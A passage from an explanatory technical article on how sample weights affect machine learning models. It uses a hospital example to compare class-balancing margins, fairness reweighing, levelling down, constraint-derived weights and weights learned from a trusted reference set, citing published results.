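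LDAM, short for label-distribution-aware margin, instead requires the true class's score to exceed the other classes' scores by a margin proportional to one over the fourth root of the true class's size. The margin for ill patients would be (8,900/1,100)^¼, or 1.69, times as wide as for healthy ones. *FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this to cells, with wider margins for the smaller cells within each class, to help fairness on the training data carry over to new people. In ordinary networks trained on the celebrity photographs, the gap between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalised odds as for classification error.

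Adding a constant to the score has the same weakness as weighting. When a score s is large, its loss is close to e^(−s), and subtracting a margin m from the score multiplies that loss by eᵐ. A margin of 1.39 is therefore equivalent to a weight of 4, and its effect fades in the same way if the scores can grow without limit. Zhai and colleagues describe a proof by Kini and colleagues that multiplying the scores changes the final boundary, while adding a constant changes only the path towards it. In the two-patient example, halving the ill patient's score inside the loss would leave the boundary twice as far from the ill patient as from the healthy one, however long training lasts. Deng and colleagues, who use added margins, respond that Kini and colleagues' example differs from theirs.

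Another option is a loss that falls more slowly than an exponential. If the loss for large scores is one divided by the score, a weight of 4 leaves the boundary permanently 1.59 times as far from the ill patient.

### Weights in fine-tuning

Many people now start from a large pretrained network and retrain only its last layer, which is a linear model with far fewer parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work in this setting if the last layer can't fit every example, but that the usual weights are too small. Let δ be the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of training examples, and let π be the rare class's share. The weight that makes the two classes' error rates equal is

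$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

The first term is the ordinary inverse-frequency ratio, which is 8.09 for the hospital. With 100 inputs, the formula gives 8.43 for 10,000 patients and 14 for 1,000 patients. With 1,000 patients and more than 220 inputs, no weight is large enough to equalise the errors. The derivation assumes squared loss and bell-shaped data.

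In tests on photographs, the formula helped most when data were scarce. With 20 training images, its weights gave much better results for the worse-served class than the ordinary ratio did. With 1,000 celebrity photographs, neither the formula nor the ratio was the best choice. Stromberg and colleagues also calculate that weighting beats subsampling here, because it equalises the errors without discarding data. Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite for networks that could memorise their training set, so the hospital should check whether its model can do so before choosing between weighting and subsampling.

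Weights also affect the fine-tuning of language models, sometimes for the worse. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) tested a method that selects training examples for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and then weights them. The weighting step made results worse unless the method first rescaled the gradients to reflect how the optimiser would use them.

### A recorded weight is not a measure of influence

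If the hospital's files show a weight of 4 for everyone in group B, an auditor can tell what the engineers intended, but the trained network may still be almost the same as if every weight had been 1.

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, come closer to measuring what an example did. They estimate how much the loss on a new case would change if someone slightly increased the weight of training example i:

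$$\frac{d\,\ell_{\text{new}}}{d\,w_i} = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell_{\text{new}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

The matrix H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the fitted parameters. An example has a large influence if its gradient is still large and points in a direction that matters for the new case. We can see this by adding the second ill patient, whose results are 3 and 0, to the two-patient example with the smaller penalty. If all three patients have a weight of 1, the ill patient near the boundary influences it about 12,000 times as much as the one farther away.

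Influence functions have their own problems in large networks. H is usually too big to compute exactly, and the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. It also describes small changes in an example's weight, which can be misleading about what would happen if the example were removed. In the case without a penalty, changing the nearer ill patient's weight from 4 to 1 has no effect on the final boundary, but removing that patient moves it enough to change the prediction for a new patient with results of 1 and 0.5 from ill to healthy.

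If the hospital has the resources, it can test this more directly by training several networks with the weights and several without. If predictions for group B differ no more between weighted and unweighted networks than between networks trained the same way from different random starting points, the weights have made no detectable difference.

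## Weights chosen to make groups equal, and which group pays

Class weighting gives every ill patient the same weight, whichever group they belong to. It isn't designed to fix a model that misses ill people in group B twice as often as in group A. Algorithmic fairness researchers therefore set weights by group and label together, so that the model treats the groups more equally. They disagree about what should be equal. The best-known method would lower the weight of the hospital's ill patients in group B.

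### Reweighing the hospital's records

That method is reweighing, which the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012. It compares each cell's size with the size it would have if illness were equally common in both groups. Group B supplies 20% of the hospital's records, and 11% of all patients are ill. If group and illness were independent, ill patients in group B would make up 0.2 × 0.11 = 2.2% of the records. They actually make up 3%. The weight is the ratio of the two shares:

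$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

For an ill patient in group B, that is 0.022/0.03, or 0.73.

| Cell | Records | Records if group and illness were independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 800 | 880 | 1.10 |
| Healthy, group A | 7,200 | 7,120 | 0.99 |
| Ill, group B | 300 | 220 | 0.73 |
| Healthy, group B | 1,700 | 1,780 | 1.05 |

With these weights, ill patients make up 11% of the total weight in each group. The groups' totals stay at 8,000 and 2,000, and the total for all ill patients stays at 1,100. The total weight of ill patients rises by 80 in group A and falls by 80 in group B.

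The formula suits some labels better than others. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with ten candidates for promotion in a fire department, which promoted five of seven white candidates and one of three Hispanic ones. Reweighing gives the promoted Hispanic candidate a weight of 1.8 and each promoted white candidate 0.84, which makes the weighted promotion rate 60% in both groups. If the difference in promotions came from discrimination, a model trained on the raw records would repeat it, so there is a good case for removing it. The hospital's label, however, records illness. If people in group B really are ill more often, removing the difference discards information about who needs care.

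### Four weights for one patient

An ill patient in group B can have a weight of 0.73, 1, 4.55 or 8.33, depending on the scheme. The last two columns of the table show how high a patient's true risk must be before the model flags them, calculated with the odds rule. The calculation assumes a 50% threshold and a flexible model that takes each patient's group as an input.

| Scheme | Ill, B | Ill, A | Healthy, B | Healthy, A | Flagged from, B | Flagged from, A |
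|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Class balance | 4.55 | 4.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 11% | 11% |
| Reweighing | 0.73 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 59% | 47% |
| Four equal cells | 8.33 | 3.13 | 1.47 | 0.35 | 15% | 10% |

Leaving every weight at 1 assumes that future patients will resemble the records and that everyone's loss matters equally. Balancing the classes assumes that the ill and the healthy should have the same total influence, regardless of group. Reweighing assumes that the model should not reflect the difference in illness rates between the groups. Making the four cells equal assumes that 300 ill people in group B should have as much influence as 7,200 healthy people in group A.

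You can't tell from the size of a patient's weight whether that patient benefits. When the four cells have equal total weight, the ill in group B get the largest weight in the table, yet the model flags people in group B only at a risk of 15% or more, compared with 10% in group A. This happens because healthy people in group B also get more than four times the weight of healthy people in group A. If the model uses group membership as an input, each group's threshold depends on the ratio of ill to healthy weights within that group. Without that input, the result also depends on how much the two groups' features overlap.

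Reweighing amounts to setting a lower threshold for group A than for group B. Relative to a false alarm, it treats a missed illness in group A as 1.59 times as bad as one in group B, which a hospital would struggle to defend as a written policy.

### How reweighing moved the missed cases

Ionescu and colleagues tested reweighing on simulated people, so they knew that every label was correct. Each data set had 10,000 people, 7,000 of them for training. One group made up 20% or 50% of the people, and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of the other group. Ionescu and colleagues simulated each of the six combinations 3,000 times. They trained six types of classifier with and without reweighing: two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. Every classifier had each person's group as an input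 and used a 50% threshold.

In the combination closest to the hospital, the smaller group had the higher rate, 13.5%. Without reweighing, logistic regression missed 30.7% of the cases in that group and about 41% in the larger one. With reweighing, it missed 36.8% and about 39%. The gap narrowed from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but 74% of the narrowing came from the smaller group's miss rate rising. That increase meant 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. The smaller group's miss rate rose by between 3.9 and 6.2 points for all six classifiers. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so someone who checked only accuracy and the gap would think that reweighing had improved fairness without making either group worse off.

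The 74% partly reflects the groups' sizes. In a population of 10,000 with this mix, the model would miss about 16 more cases in the smaller group after reweighing and about 17 fewer in the larger one, so the total would barely change. One could defend this shift, because the smaller group had the lower miss rate to begin with.

That defence fails if the smaller group isn't better off at the start. The decision tree's miss rates for the two groups were almost equal before reweighing, but afterwards the smaller group's was 4.3 points higher. The hospital's model already misses 50% of ill patients in group B and 25% in group A. Reweighing would probably widen that gap, because the formula uses only the sizes of the cells, not the model's errors.

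The cost to the group with the higher rate depended heavily on its size:

| Its share of the population | Rates in the two groups | Rise in its miss rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% and 10% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% and 10% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10% and 7% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10% and 7% | 2.0 points | 20 |

Ionescu and colleagues explain the pattern with the odds rule. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighing changes the log-odds of everyone in group g by

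$$\ln\frac{P(\text{ill})}{1-P(\text{ill})} \;-\; \ln\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid g)}{1-P(\text{ill}\mid g)}$$

These weights move each group's rate towards the overall rate. The larger group mostly determines the overall rate, so the smaller group's rate has farther to move. For the group with the higher rate, the shift was −0.26 when it was the minority and −0.07 when it was the majority. In the hospital, the shift would be −0.36 for group B and +0.11 for group A.

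The same formula probably explains why reweighing only halved the difference in the shares flagged, from 4.1 points to 2.1. Reweighing removes the difference between the log-odds of the groups' overall rates, which was only about 0.34, but the log-odds for people with the same features differed by 0.7 between the groups.

A small group can also gain. When the smaller group had the lower rate, 7%, reweighing cut its miss rate by 11.2 points and raised the larger group's by 2.0. When the two groups had equal rates, reweighing changed almost nothing.

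### If the records undercount a group

Ionescu and colleagues stress that their simulations cover only correctly recorded cases. If doctors screen one group less often, as may happen with postpartum depression, its recorded rate will be too low, and reweighing may correct a harm rather than cause one.

Suppose the true rate in group B is 15%, but doctors have diagnosed only half the cases. The records then show 150 ill people in group B, and the overall recorded rate is 9.5%. Reweighing gives each recorded ill patient in group B a weight of 1.27 instead of 0.73, and raises the group's weighted rate from 7.5% to 9.5%, which is closer to 15% but still well short of it. It also lowers group A's rate from 10% to 9.5%, although group A's records were right. The hospital could learn much more by screening a random sample of group B.

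The simulations were also limited to features unrelated to group membership and to a single threshold. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that a hospital wanting equal miss rates might do better with a separate threshold for each group, but they did not test this. They consider reweighing suitable when the same share of each group should be flagged and there is evidence that the model recommends one group too often and the other too rarely.

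### More weight or more records

Rolf and colleagues studied a simpler correction, importance weights that depend only on a person's group. They used five data sets, kept the amount of training data fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100%. Weighting helped most when one group was almost absent, and the benefit shrank as the mix of records improved. Weighting had little effect on random forests that predicted incomes or who would earn a certificate in an online course. It increased the loss of a logistic regression that predicted readers' ratings of history and fantasy books.

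They also proved that weights are usually an imprecise substitute for records. For a fixed model and almost any combination of group weights and group sizes, another combination with the same total number of records gives the same expected weighted loss with less variance. The better combination has more records and a smaller weight for a group that had a large weight in the original.

To find the best mix, Rolf and colleagues assumed that a group's loss falls with both its own number of records, n_g, and the total, n:

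$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The constants σ_g and τ_g measure how much the group's own records and everyone's records matter, and δ_g is the loss that no amount of data removes. If γ_g is the group's share of the population, the mix with the lowest average loss gives each group a share of the records proportional to

$$(\gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$$

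If p is 1 and σ is the same in both groups, the hospital gets the lowest average loss by taking a third of its records from group B, although the group makes up only a fifth of its patients. This is true even without giving group B any priority. The hospital has fewer records from group B, so each new one reduces that group's loss by more than a new record from group A reduces group A's.

The formula is hard to use in practice. In a test with the book ratings, Rolf and colleagues estimated the constants from a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre, then planned a data set eight times the pilot's size, this time aiming to minimise the loss on whichever genre did worse. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share of history books ranged from almost zero to 82%.

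### Levelling down

The hospital could make its miss rates equal without detecting any more ill people. Its model misses 150 of the 300 ill people in group B and 200 of the 800 in group A. A worse model that missed 400 in group A would miss 50% of the ill people in both groups, so it would satisfy equal opportunity.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness measures in current use achieve equality by making results worse, either for everyone or for the groups that had been doing better. They call this levelling down. They trace it to measures that define fairness only as the size of the gap between groups, so that closing the gap counts as progress however it happens. They call this approach "strict egalitarianism by default" and object that the field's supposed purpose is to improve outcomes for disadvantaged groups.

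Saini and colleagues give an example with two people in group A and four in group B. A model accepts nobody in group A and three people in group B, and it is right about four of the six. After reweighting, it accepts nobody in group A and one person in group B, and is still right about four. The difference in acceptance rates has fallen from 75 points to 25. Two people in group B are no longer accepted, and one of them should have been. Group A's outcomes haven't changed, although Saini and colleagues say that outcomes have become worse for both groups.

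A gap between groups can also shrink because the model gets worse for both. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, the gap in true positive rates grew as positive cases became scarcer in one group, then shrank when they became extremely scarce. It shrank because the uncorrected model was finding fewer cases in both groups.

One reply to the objection is that the apparent loss may not be real. Ionescu and colleagues note that in lending, a drop in accuracy isn't necessarily a problem if the old decisions were discriminatory, because accuracy then measures agreement with bad decisions. Another reply applies when resources are scarce. If the hospital can offer only 445 follow-up appointments, an appointment that someone in group A no longer gets can go to someone in group B. Lowering one group's rate is then a transfer, provided that the hospital does offer the appointment to someone else. Some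 people would add that equality matters in itself, for example because a group that the hospital fails more often has reason to distrust it, but this is a weak reason for missing another 200 ill people.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell leave open that levelling down could sometimes be justified. Their complaint is that researchers don't do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to justify it, and they propose judging fairness by harms instead. The simplest useful report would state how many people in each group the model missed before and after the correction. (Whether a fairness constraint leaves people better off on the whole is a separate question, which economists study as one of welfare.)

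### Weights that follow from a stated target

Reweighing fixes the weights before anyone has trained a model. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, start from a stated target instead, such as miss rates within two points of each other, and derive the weights from it. They look for the model with the fewest errors that meets the target. To do this they give each constraint k a multiplier λ_k, which acts as a price for breaking it, and minimise

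$$\text{error rate} + \sum_k \lambda_k\,(\text{gap}_k - \text{allowed gap}_k)$$

The gap is an average over patients, so the price can be divided among them as a change in the cost of each prediction. Suppose the target is equal opportunity. Missing an ill patient costs 1, and flagging one costs nothing in ordinary training. The method changes the cost of flagging an ill patient to δ_A in group A and δ_B in group B, and the two must balance:

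$$800\,\delta_A + 300\,\delta_B = 0$$

An ill patient's weight is 1 − δ, the penalty for missing the patient minus the penalty for flagging them. The hospital's model misses too many ill people in group B, so δ_B should be negative. If δ_B is −0.4, then δ_A is 0.15, and an ill patient gets a weight of 1.4 in group B and 0.85 in group A. The weights of healthy patients don't change.

Demographic parity gives different weights because its target is the share of each group flagged, whether or not people are ill, so the adjustment applies to everyone in a group. Suppose a model flags more of group B than of group A, and δ_B is 0.2. Group A is four times as large, so δ_A is −0.05. A healthy patient's weight is 1 + δ, because flagging a healthy person was already an error.

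| Target | Ill, B | Ill, A | Healthy, B | Healthy, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, δ_B = −0.4 | 1.40 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Demographic parity, δ_B = 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 0.95 |

With the weights for demographic parity, a flexible model would flag people in group B at a true risk of 60% or more and people in group A at 47.5% or more, almost the same thresholds as under reweighing. But the hospital's model already flags nearly equal shares of the two groups, so its δ would be close to zero and every weight close to 1. Reweighing would still give ill people in group B a weight of 0.73.

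To find the multipliers, the method trains a model with the current weights, measures the gaps, raises the multiplier of any constraint the model violates, and trains again. At the end it keeps all the models and picks one at random for each prediction, so two identical patients could get different answers. For people who want a single model, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values for δ and choosing the best result. With two groups, the search covers one number for demographic parity and two for equalised odds. With four groups, it covers three and six, which they consider too much computation.

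The hospital can explain to an auditor why an ill patient in group B has a weight of 1.4. It wanted equal miss rates, and a smaller weight left the gap between the groups too wide. Somebody still has to defend the choice of target and the size of the allowed gap. The gap also has to stay within that limit for future patients, and Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee of this is looser for small groups, because a gap measured on 300 ill people is less certain than one measured on 800.

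The method can level down, making the groups equal by doing worse on the better-served one, because it closes the gap in whatever way adds the fewest errors. If ill people in group B look much like healthy ones, finding more of them will cause many false alarms, so the method may reach equality with fewer errors by missing more ill people in group A.

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on four data sets, including incomes from the US census and reoffending among defendants whom courts had scored with a program called COMPAS. Their method usually matched or beat the others. Reweighing was accurate for the gap it reached, but that gap was often still substantial. Almost all the methods could greatly reduce the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy, except on Dutch census data. This is encouraging for anyone worried about levelling down, although Ionescu and colleagues'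 results show how much overall accuracy can leave out.

### Different weights within a group

Every method so far gives the same weight to everyone in a cell. Chai and Wang (2022), in *Fairness with Adaptive Weights*, give each group the same total weight, c, but divide it within the group according to how badly the model currently does on each person. If ℓᵢ is the loss on person i, the weights solve

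$$\max_{w}\; \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i - \alpha\sum_i w_i^2 \qquad \text{with } \sum_i w_i = c,\; w_i \ge 0$$

Without the second term, all the weight would go to the one person with the largest loss. The penalty α spreads it out, and the solution is

$$w_i = \max\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\lambda}{2\alpha},\, 0\right)$$

where λ is a cut-off that makes the weights add up to c. For example, take four people with losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, a total weight of 4 and an α of 0.25. The cut-off is 0.5, so the weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The two people whom the model already handles well stop counting. If α were 10, all four weights would be between 0.96 and 1.06. The method then retrains the model with the new weights, recalculates the losses and repeats until the weights settle.

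Chai and Wang averaged results over five random splits of each data set. The table gives accuracy, then the gap in true positive rates in percentage points.

| | Ordinary training | Fixed balancing weights | Separate thresholds | Chai and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (US census) | 84.1%, gap 14.6 | 78.4%, gap 1.6 | 82.2%, gap 4.1 | 82.4%, gap 1.7 |
| Credit risk (Germany) | 71.6%, gap 8.3 | 68.2%, gap 21.0 | 70.6%, gap 2.5 | 70.6%, gap 0.6 |
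| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 65.2%, gap 21.1 | 62.2%, gap 6.5 | 63.4%, gap 1.1 | 63.4%, gap 1.0 |

The adaptive weights clearly beat the fixed ones, but on COMPAS they did no better than training normally and then choosing a threshold for each group. Their advantage over separate thresholds is that the decision doesn't have to use a person's group. The German result may also be less impressive than it looks. About 70% of the applicants in that data set are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would be about 70% accurate with no gap.

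A high loss can mean that a person is hard to classify or that their label is wrong, and the formula gives a large weight in both cases. Chai and Wang tested this by adding wrong labels and found their method more stable than the alternatives. *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (2023) instead gives more weight to people close to the decision boundary, to help fairness on the training data carry over to new people.

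Another way to set individual weights is to use influence functions, which estimate how a small change in one person's weight would alter the loss on other people. *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence* (2022) calculates each training example's effect on both fairness and predictive performance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, calculate each example's effect on the total loss of each group. They then find examples that favour the privileged group and harm the other, and reduce their weights to between 0 and 1. One version gives all these examples the same weight, while another chooses a weight for each, within limits on how much performance may suffer.

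They tested both versions with logistic regression on seven data sets and four fairness measures, making 28 comparisons. The common weight cut the measured unfairness by more than half in 17 comparisons, and individual weights did so in 19.

Individual weights are harder to explain to the people concerned. Anyone can check a reweighing weight from the four cell counts, but under IFFair, two ill patients in group B could have weights of 1 and 0.2 because of how their gradients align with those of thousands of other people. Methods that learn fairness weights from a trusted reference set have the same problem.

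### Searching for the weights

Saini and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to set one weight per cell. It starts with 20 random sets of weights between 0 and 2, trains a model with each, and scores the models on predictive performance and fairness. It then combines the better sets, makes random changes, and repeats this for 50 generations, which takes about 1,000 evaluations. This produces several models with different trade-offs between performance and fairness, and someone has to choose among them.

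They compared these evolved weights with reweighing and with no weights on 11 data sets, using random forests. The score was the hypervolume, which is larger when a menu covers more and better trade-offs. The number of data sets on which evolved weights were significantly better than both alternatives depended on what the algorithm was optimising:

| Measures optimised | Data sets out of 11 |
|---|---|
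| Accuracy and demographic parity | 9 |
| AUC and demographic parity | 8 |
| AUC and false negative rates | 5 |
| Accuracy and false negative rates | 3 |

Saini and colleagues suspect that demographic parity is easier to improve partly because a model can do so by levelling down. The design of the comparison also favours evolved weights. They trained 1,000 models with each method, but those trained with reweighing differed only in random seed, while the evolved weights produced a much wider variety. They then used the test data to pick the best trade-offs from each set. A hospital that had to choose one model in advance might see a smaller benefit.

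Their measure for false negative rates also affects which groups the algorithm protects. It takes the difference between each group's false negative rate and the overall rate, then multiplies it by the group's ill members as a share of everyone in the data. With several groups, a very small one could have a very high false negative rate and barely affect the score.

Ma and colleagues instead search for the best amount of synthetic data. They begin with two ways imbalance can lower one group's true positive rate when the model doesn't know anyone's group. One is group size, which, as described earlier, can hurt a smaller group that needs different predictions. The other is prevalence, which works against the group with the lower illness rate. In the hospital, the two can hurt different groups, because B is smaller but A has the lower illness rate.

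Removing the difference in prevalence means adding ill patients to group A until its rate is also 15%. Ma and colleagues show that this multiplies the predicted odds of illness for a patient with features x by

$$1 + (\text{OR}-1)\,\omega_A(x)$$

Here OR = 1.59 is the odds of illness in group B divided by the odds in group A, and ω_A(x) is the share of ill people with features x who belong to group A. The correction raises the odds by 59% if they all belong to group A, by 29% if half do, and not at all if none do. It never lowers the odds, so unlike reweighing, it doesn't make the model miss more ill people in group B. It does cause more false alarms for healthy people in either group who resemble the ill people in group A.

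Ma and colleagues prove that making all four cells equal narrows the gap in true positive rates under certain conditions. One condition is that the larger group also has the higher rate, so the proof doesn't cover the hospital. Even where the proof applies, some of the gap can remain, because equal numbers don't make ill people in one group as easy to recognise as those in the other.

Their method, accuracy-constrained adaptive synthetic augmentation (ACASA), therefore starts with no synthetic records and changes the amount in one cell at a time. It tests each change on held-out real records. It accepts the change that narrows the gap most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit, and it stops when no change helps enough. In the main simulation, the limit was one percentage point. The smaller group had 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative cases, and the larger had 2,000 and 3,000.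 The table shows averages over 200 runs, measured on a test set with four equal cells.

| | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.0 points | 61.9% | 0.771 |
| Four equal cells, using weights | 23.6 points | 73.5% | 0.792 |
| Four equal cells, using SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% | 0.813 |
| ACASA, using weights | 16.7 points | 73.1% | 0.806 |
| ACASA, using SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% | 0.821 |

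Choosing the amount for each cell narrowed the gap by another 6.9 points, with either weights or SMOTE. Using SMOTE instead of weights narrowed it by only 2.2 points. Most of the improvement over equal cells therefore came from deciding which cells should count more, and weights can do that without adding synthetic people to the data. Some of the gain in accuracy is a threshold effect, because a third of the training cases were positive but half of the test cases were.

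Ma and colleagues also predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, with men and women as the groups. ACASA again left smaller gaps than equal cells did. When they chose a separate threshold for each group, models trained on equal cells sometimes did worse than models trained on the original data, while models trained with ACASA did better.

ACASA's weights, like those of Agarwal and colleagues, follow from a stated target, but the limit on lost accuracy is also a value judgement. For the hospital, a limit of one percentage point would allow 100 more errors per 10,000 patients in exchange for a smaller gap. Under this limit, a missed illness and a false alarm each count as one error, and the extra errors may fall on any group.

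## Weights learned from a trusted reference set

Agarwal and colleagues' method computes weights from a stated limit on the gap between groups. The hospital could instead pick a small set of patients whose records it trusts, called the reference set. An optimisation would then choose the weights on all the other records so that the trained model does as well as possible on those patients. Nobody would have to decide how much an ill patient in group B should count, but that weight would depend on who is in the reference set.

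Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, set this out as two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary weighted training, which gives the best parameters for a given set of weights. The outer problem is to find the weights whose trained model has the lowest average loss on the M reference patients:

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \qquad\qquad w^* = \arg\min_{w\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell^{\text{ref}}_j\big(\theta^*(w)\big)$$

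Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every set of weights tried. Ren and colleagues therefore choose new weights at every training step, considering only the effect of that step.

### How one step sets the weights

Each step of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training patients and give each a trial weight εᵢ, which starts at zero.
2. Write down where a training step with those weights would take the model: θ − α Σ εᵢ∇ℓᵢ, where α is the step size.
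3. Calculate how fast the reference loss would change if each εᵢ rose slightly above zero.
4. Give each patient a weight proportional to how fast the reference loss would fall. If it would rise, the weight is zero.
5. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1, and take the real training step with them.

The derivative in the third step has a simple form. If g_ref is the gradient of the average reference loss and gᵢ is the gradient of training patient i's loss, then

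$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ref}}}{\partial \varepsilon_i}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\alpha\; g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_i$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds the results. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, so a patient gets weight if learning from that patient's record would also improve the model for the reference patients, and no weight if it would make the model worse for them. Ren and colleagues rule out negative weights because training a model to increase someone's loss tends to be unstable.

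Suppose a model has two parameters and a batch has three patients, with gradients (2, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 1). If the reference gradient is (1, 0), the dot products are 2, 1 and −1, so the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the reference gradient is (0, 1), the dot products are 1, 3 and 1, so the weights are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Patient 3 now counts as much as patient 1, although neither patient's record has changed.

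Now suppose the reference gradient is (1, 0) for people in group A and (0, 1) for people in group B. A mixed reference set has a gradient in between. The last two columns of the table show how much a small step lowers each group's reference loss, per unit of step size.

| Group B's share of the reference set | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Fall in A's loss | Fall in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
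| 0% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 1.56 | 1.88 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 | 1.43 | 2.14 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 1.26 | 2.16 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.20 |

With equal weights, the falls would be 0.67 for group A and 1.67 for group B, so in this example the learned weights never leave either group worse off than equal weights would. But patient 3 counts only if more than half of the reference set comes from group B. A reference set with the hospital's own mix, 20% from group B, would exclude this patient from the step.

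The mix of labels in the reference set matters in the same way. Suppose half of the reference patients are ill and the model, as in the earlier example, gives every patient the same probability of illness, p. While p is below 50%, raising it lowers the reference loss, so every ill patient in the batch gets a positive weight and every healthy patient gets zero. Once p passes 50%, the healthy patients get all the weight. The model therefore stays near 50%, as it would with inverse-frequency weights. If 11% of the reference patients were ill, it would stay near 11%. A hospital that uses a balanced reference set has in effect chosen balanced class weights, and its model will overestimate risk for the same reason.

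The algorithm takes about three times as long as ordinary training. It also discards each batch's weights after using them, so the hospital would need to log the weights to show them to an auditor.

Ren and colleagues prove that the reference loss never rises if the steps are small enough and each one uses the whole reference set. They stress that their method differs from training on the reference set alone, which would overfit badly. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, a network trained only on the 100 reference images was 15.9% accurate, while one that used them to weight the other images reached 86.7%.

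### Rare digits and missed labels

Ren and colleagues tested the method on class imbalance by training a small network to tell handwritten fours from nines, using 5,000 images with up to 200 nines for every four. The reference set had ten images, five of each digit. At 200 to 1, the error rate was only about two percentage points higher than with milder imbalance, while inverse-frequency weights and balanced resampling did much worse. At that ratio the data contain only about 25 fours, so about a fifth of them were in the reference set.

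Their other experiments concern wrong labels. In one, the researchers relabelled 40% of the images in every class as a single "background" class, a situation like that of a hospital where doctors have missed many diagnoses. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training then reached 59.5% accuracy, and learned weights reached 86.7%. However, much of that gain came from having some correctly labelled images. A network that trained normally, stopped early and then trained a little more on the same reference images reached 85.2%. Learned weights had a clearer lead over this method on CIFAR-100, 59.3% to 55.2%.

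When the wrong labels were spread evenly over all classes, random weights did almost as well as learned ones on CIFAR-10 (86.1% and 86.9%, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training). Ren and colleagues suspect that constantly changing the weights stops the network from memorising errors, whatever the weights are. In the background test, random weights reached only 69.5%, so the reference set made a difference there.

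### A curve from loss to weight

Ren and colleagues' weights can change sharply from one step to the next. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) makes them steadier by learning a rule that turns a training example's loss into its weight. The rule is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units that outputs a value between 0 and 1. At each training step, the algorithm makes a trial update to the model with the current rule, adjusts the rule to lower the reference loss, and then makes the real update with the adjusted rule. If the examples whose gradients agree with the reference gradient mostly have high losses, the rule learns to give high-loss examples more weight.

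Anyone can plot the finished rule as a curve. With imbalanced classes, the curve rose, because examples of rare classes tend to have high losses. With wrong labels it fell. On a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, it rose for small losses and fell for large ones, so the photographs that the network found moderately hard counted most. Like Chai and Wang's formula, though, the curve can't tell a patient who is hard to classify from one with a wrong label if both have the same loss. (Other methods set weights from the loss without any reference set.)

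The table shows Shu and colleagues' results on image data with imbalanced classes, using ten reference images per class. "Fine-tuning" means training normally, then training further on the reference images.

| Data set and imbalance | No weights | Cui and colleagues' weights | Fine-tuning | Ren and colleagues | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 to 1 | 65.7% | 68.89% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 68.91% |
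| CIFAR-10, 100 to 1 | 70.4% | 74.6% | 71.3% | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 92.9% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 89.3% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 to 1 | 34.8% | 36.2% | 38.2% | 33.4% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 to 1 | 38.3% | 39.6% | 41.8% | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 64.1% | 70.4% |

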